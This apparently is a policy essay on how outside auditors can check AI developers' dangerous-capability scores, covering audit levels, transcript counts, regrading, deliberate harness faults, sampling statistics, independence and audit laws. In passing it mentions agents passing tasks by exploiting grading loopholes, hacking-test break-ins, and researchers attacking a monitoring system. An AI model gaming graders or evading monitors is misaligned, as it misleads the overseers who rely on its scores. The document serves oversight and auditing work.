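| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

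The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

An auditor at AAL-1 takes the company's statements largely at face value, so they would probably not notice a miscounted crash. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests to confirm that it ran them as described. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such an auditor might conclude "We independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations." But if the auditor used the company's harness, they would reproduce its faults too, and a perfect match would show only that the company had honestly reported what its software calculated. The proposal lists checks by teams with "no shared dependencies" only at AAL-4. Separately checking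 a single score takes much less work than the rest of AAL-4, so there is little reason to wait until that level to do it.

An auditor needs to use its access to run tests that could show the developer's claim is false, because access alone isn't evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that outside evaluators' access to AI companies produces useful results. Anthropic, for example, had complete access to the transcripts of its hacking tests for months before it searched them and found the break-ins. In their pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found weaknesses by attacking the monitoring system themselves.

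### Fixing the claim and collecting the records

Suppose the 48.4% comes from 1,000 runs. The developer applies stricter safeguards at 50%, so it has decided the model doesn't need them. But 12% of the runs crashed at random, and the harness counted them as failures. Without the crashes, the model would have succeeded 55% of the time. The auditor doesn't know about the crashes and has to find out whether the score is right.

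The auditor and developer should first agree on a written claim, before the auditor sees any results. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Here, the claim might be that a particular version of the model, with its safeguards off and a specified set of tools, succeeds in fewer than half of its attempts at these tasks. The two sides should also agree on how to count crashes, refusals and cheating, and on how large a discrepancy counts as a disagreement.

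A claim fixed in advance stops either side from choosing the counting rule that gives the answer it prefers. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on the counting rule. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify developers' stated safety claims and report the results publicly. But even a precise claim and a correct score provide little evidence about the danger if the hacking tasks are nothing like real attacks.

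The auditor then needs the exact model version, the harness and its settings, and a transcript of every attempt, including those that failed. Masters and colleagues designed a publication format, the *rollout card*, to hold this kind of record. A card contains the task, the environment, the agent's actions and their results, the timing, and how the run ended. A crash is recorded as an ending, so crashed runs stay in the log. The card also includes the rule behind each reported score and lists the runs and details that the rule left out. If a company has to withhold part of a record for privacy or licensing reasons, the card lists what is missing and why.

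An auditor can learn a lot by counting records. If the developer made 1,000 attempts, there should be 1,000 transcripts and a matching number of requests in the logs of the servers that ran the model. Comparing these counts would expose missing runs and undisclosed retries. It could also expose a whole group of transcripts that somebody overlooked, as happened in Anthropic's first search for incidents. It wouldn't expose anything that appears in neither the transcripts nor the server logs.

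It is harder to confirm that the audited model is the version the company releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies submit a model to an outside auditor at least a week before release, but acknowledges that this check is "a nontrivial problem". Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the two versions, which could expose a substituted model but might miss a small late change.

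### Recalculating the score and grading a sample again

The auditor then writes a new program to calculate the score from the records. It finds 484 passes, 396 completed failures and 120 crashes. The score is 48.4% if crashes count as failures and 55.0% if they are left out, so the developer's decision depends on a rule it may not have known its software applied. The crashes in this example are random, so 55.0% is the better estimate. If difficult tasks crashed more often, leaving out the crashes would overstate the model's ability, and the auditor would have to rerun the crashed tasks.

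Recalculation catches errors in counting, averaging and statistics. It would probably have caught METR's penalty on the slope, because someone fitting the curve from METR's written description would have no reason to include one. But recalculation starts from the recorded verdicts, so it can't reveal that a grader rejected a valid solution.

People who know the subject should regrade separate random samples of the passes and of the failures. They shouldn't see the original verdicts or know which result the developer hopes for. Ideally, two people grade each run before comparing notes. They may find valid solutions that the original grader rejected, and passes that the agent got by exploiting a loophole.

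Human graders can still repeat the original mistake if they rely on a faulty answer key, so they should work out at least some of the answers themselves. They may also miss faults that don't appear in the transcript. For example, a harness might send the model a shortened conversation but save the complete one, and the grader would then think the model had forgotten text it never received.

### Breaking the harness on purpose

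Before the new model is ready, an auditor can test the harness by submitting work whose correct verdict is known, such as a correct solution in an unusual format, a solution with one subtle error, and an agent that does nothing. The harness should pass the first and fail the other two.

The auditor could also cause faults deliberately, by stopping a run just before it succeeds, cutting its connection or replacing the model's answer with an empty reply, and then check what the harness reports. In the example, stopping ten otherwise successful runs would lower the score without any warning, which would expose the rule about crashes. If a test is supposed to have no internet access, the auditor would try to load a web page from inside it.

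This method can find faults that ordinary runs rarely trigger, but only if the auditor thinks of them. It can also miss faults that depend on how a particular model behaves, such as the memory limit that stopped only models that installed large statistics libraries. The auditor can test human graders the same way, by adding runs with known errors to their sample. The share of these errors they miss is an estimate of the share of real errors they miss.

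Finally, the auditor should run some of the tasks in separately written software. This can expose faults in how the original harness builds prompts, supplies tools or enforces time limits. Those faults may not be visible in the recorded verdicts. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests a similar check, in which the auditor runs both the company's own setup and a standard one and reports both scores.

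A small rerun is weak evidence if the auditor compares only the totals. If the second harness works perfectly, its expected score is 55%. With 200 attempts, the difference from 48.4% would be statistically significant only about 40% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, this rises to about 84%. Comparing the harnesses task by task and reading the transcripts where they disagree is usually more informative. If both harnesses use the same tasks and grading code, neither comparison will reveal a fault in them.

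If the auditor and the developer still disagree, the published report should give both scores and explain the difference. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of company staff. The report should also describe the audit itself, including the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing evaluation reports leave these details out.

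Publishing an audit lets other people look for mistakes in it, but the findings go out of date. An update to the harness could introduce a new fault the next day. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change.

### How many transcripts to read

Suppose an auditor reads n randomly chosen transcripts and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

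p ≈ 3 / n

If a reader finds no errors in n transcripts, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 3 / n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate could still be about 3% after 100 transcripts with no errors found, and about 1% after 300. If the reader catches only a share d of the errors, the limit becomes 3 / (n × d). For a reader who misses three errors in ten, finding none in 300 transcripts gives a limit of about 1.4%.

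The number of transcripts an auditor needs depends on how close the reported score is to the threshold for a decision. If a developer reports 40% and the alarm threshold is 50%, a sixth of the recorded failures would have to be wrong to hide a true score of 50%. If the reported score is 48%, a much smaller share would be enough.

| Reported score | Share of recorded failures that would have to be wrong | Failures to read, if none is wrong |
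|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.6% | about 10 |
| 40% | 16.7% | about 18 |
| 45% | 9.1% | about 33 |
| 48% | 3.8% | about 78 |

These figures hold only if the reader catches every error, and they leave out random variation between runs, which also matters near the threshold. The auditor must also choose the runs at random. Reading 30 attempts at each of ten tasks is closer to making ten observations than 300, because one broken task can spoil all 30 attempts at it.

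Random sampling is close to useless for rare events. A random sample of 1,000 from the 141,006 transcripts in Anthropic's first search would very probably have contained none of the six break-ins. By the rule of three, an auditor who found none could only have concluded with 95% confidence that the whole collection contained no more than about 420. The auditor would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

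An auditor looking for rare events therefore has to search the whole record for specific signs, such as a public web address in a test that should be offline. To test the search, someone other than its designer can plant 30 incidents in the records. If the search finds all 30, then by the rule of three its miss rate for incidents like those is probably no more than 10%. Real incidents may be harder to recognise than planted ones, and some may leave none of the signs the search looks for.

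AI will have to do much of the searching in an audit, and it isn't very reliable. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach delegated much of their analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An audit that relies on agents should therefore test them with planted cases and report how many the agents missed.

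Auditors also need the complete test logs to do a full search. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, auditors at AAL-2 get samples of the logs, which are enough to check an ordinary score but not to find six runs among 141,006.

### Six kinds of independence

An audit can be independent of a developer in some ways and depend on it in others.

| | What independence requires | A case without it |
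|---|---|---|
| Code | The auditor's software shares no code with the developer's | Three agent frameworks gave the same false result because they used the same faulty question loader |
| Data | The auditor has checked or replaced the tasks and the answer key | Any harness using FrontierMath's original answers would have repeated their errors |
| Graders | The graders don't share the mistakes or preferences of the original grader or the tested model | GPT-5 was more lenient than other graders towards three OpenAI models |
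| People | The auditor picks its own team and interviewees, and nobody on the team built the test | OpenAI decides which of its staff some assessors may speak to |
| Money | Payment doesn't depend on the findings, and the auditor does no other major business with the developer | Goodfire has a commercial relationship with OpenAI |
| Publication | The developer can't block or rewrite a finding | Anthropic could veto one review of its August risk report |

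The AI Evaluator Forum's letter sets minimum conditions for money and publication. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find, and the evaluators should keep full editorial control. These conditions are sensible, but an organisation could meet all of them, use the developer's harness without checking it, and honestly report wrong results.

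An auditor with a conflict of interest can still produce useful evidence if other people can repeat the work. The CORE-Bench corrections began with a researcher whose employer stood to gain from them, but the benchmark's own team could check his findings.

An auditor can measure independence in code, data and graders by planting errors and counting how many get past both checks. This is worth doing because, under the shared-error formula, a modest correlation between the two checks' errors can remove most of the benefit of the second check. Nobody can measure the effect of money or personal ties as directly, so an audit has to rely more on disclosure and rules there.

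An auditor's dependence on a company may be hardest for readers to notice when the company controls who works on the audit. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of its assessors' teams. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also lets it withhold information for reasons such as security risks or protecting intellectual property. These powers may be reasonable precautions, but a company could use them to steer an audit away from a weak spot without editing the report.

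### What the law requires

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year.

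The auditor has to check whether the company complied with the law and assess its internal controls. They need technical expertise in the safety of advanced models and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The company has to publish a redacted copy of the report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. A company that fails to have an audit or publish a compliant report faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

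Lawyers' summaries of the Act differ on how much the state will see. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says the state agency and the attorney general get the full report, while Mondaq says the company sends them the redacted copy. The difference matters because redaction could hide the details needed to check a score.

It is also unclear whether an Illinois audit would catch a faulty harness. As Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains, a developer must publish a framework describing how it sets risk thresholds, tests its models against them and uses independent third parties to evaluate the risks. An auditor could confirm that the developer in the example ran its hacking test, got 48.4% and followed its rule for scores below 50%. The company would have complied with its framework even though the score was wrong.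 A more demanding auditor might treat the harness as one of the company's internal controls and test it. The law seems to allow this, but much will depend on which auditing standards become accepted.

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California wants mandatory AI audits but that its lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. In their 2025 versions, state bill SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Both approaches could help exclude auditors who are unqualified or have conflicts of interest, but a registered auditor could still accept a developer's score without looking at the transcripts.

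The EU's AI Act does not explicitly call for audits of companies' evaluation procedures, according to a January article in Fortune (2026). Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), companies that sign the code must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Evaluators can run new tests if they have access to the model, but to check the company's own scores, they would also need its transcripts. A company might dispute whether "adequate information" includes them.

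The White House accord is the vaguest of these rules. Its signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and NPR notes that evaluators have no uniform set of rules to follow. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI's agreements with four assessors satisfy the accord. A company could probably comply without letting anyone recalculate a score.

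As these sources describe them, none of the rules explicitly requires an auditor to regrade runs or repeat a test in separate software. A regulator could add a fairly short requirement that the auditor obtain the complete run records and recalculate any score a company uses to help decide that a model is safe enough to release.

### Objections to independent audits

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. For a company at the Illinois revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, which seems affordable for a product that might help someone carry out a cyberattack. A small company or a university team would find it much harder to pay for an audit.

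Checking one score should cost far less than auditing a company. Two people each reading 78 transcripts, at two hours per transcript, would spend 312 hours in total, or about two months' work for one person. The rerun and the engineering would add to this, and transcripts from long hacking tasks could take longer to read. An auditor can save money by concentrating on the few scores that affect a decision. Cost is also a reason to make audits compulsory, because a company that pays for them voluntarily is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't.

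Companies also worry that an auditor with access to a model's internal workings could expose trade secrets. The developer, in turn, could learn the auditor's private test questions and train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that outside evaluation has to protect both sides. One option is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment in which the auditor can run approved tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. MINT Research reports that AVERI used one in an audit at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and UK AISI have tested a similar system, according to Brundage and colleagues, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

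Keeping questions secret can let errors in them go unnoticed, as the errors in FrontierMath's hidden problems suggest. Auditors who keep their questions private should therefore have a second group of experts check them. For much of the work, simpler precautions may be enough, such as reading transcripts on the company's premises and devices.

There may not be enough qualified auditors. When Illinois was considering its law, the industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work.

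The steps of an audit call for different skills. An accounting firm could probably count transcripts, reconcile them with server logs and check that a company had followed its own rules. It would need outside help to judge whether an unusual attack on a web browser had worked. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for such tasks. An August 2026 Fortune article arguing for the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, predicts that a guaranteed market for independent verification would attract engineers and evaluators. That would take time, and AI companies will be competing for the same people.

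An auditor that depends on its client for work has a reason to go easy on that client. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, and Brundage said it took no compensation for the DeepMind audit, but a whole industry could hardly operate without such money. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* favours nonprofit auditors funded by companies, governments and donors, so that no single funder is essential. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that audits the auditors. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

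A regulator could also assign the auditor and charge the company, which would then have no say in who did the work. Illinois already lets its agency divide the costs of administering the law among large developers, and a similar fee could pay for audits. Regulators can be too close to an industry as well, so the auditor would still need the right to publish.

Finally, an audit may take longer than developers have before a release. An AAL-2 audit lasts months, while Irregular typically gets 48 to 72 hours for a set of tests. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside assessors work inside companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing only the final version comes too late for some risks, because companies use models internally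 long before releasing them.

Auditors can also do much of their work on a harness while the model is still in training, by testing it with known answers and deliberate faults. That leaves the transcripts and the rerun for the final weeks. If this still takes too long, the developer can treat a score close to the threshold as provisional. In the example, it would apply the stricter safeguards at 48.4% and remove them later if the audit confirmed the score. Some users would face unnecessary restrictions for a few weeks, but that is a fairly small harm compared with releasing a dangerous model because of a counting error.
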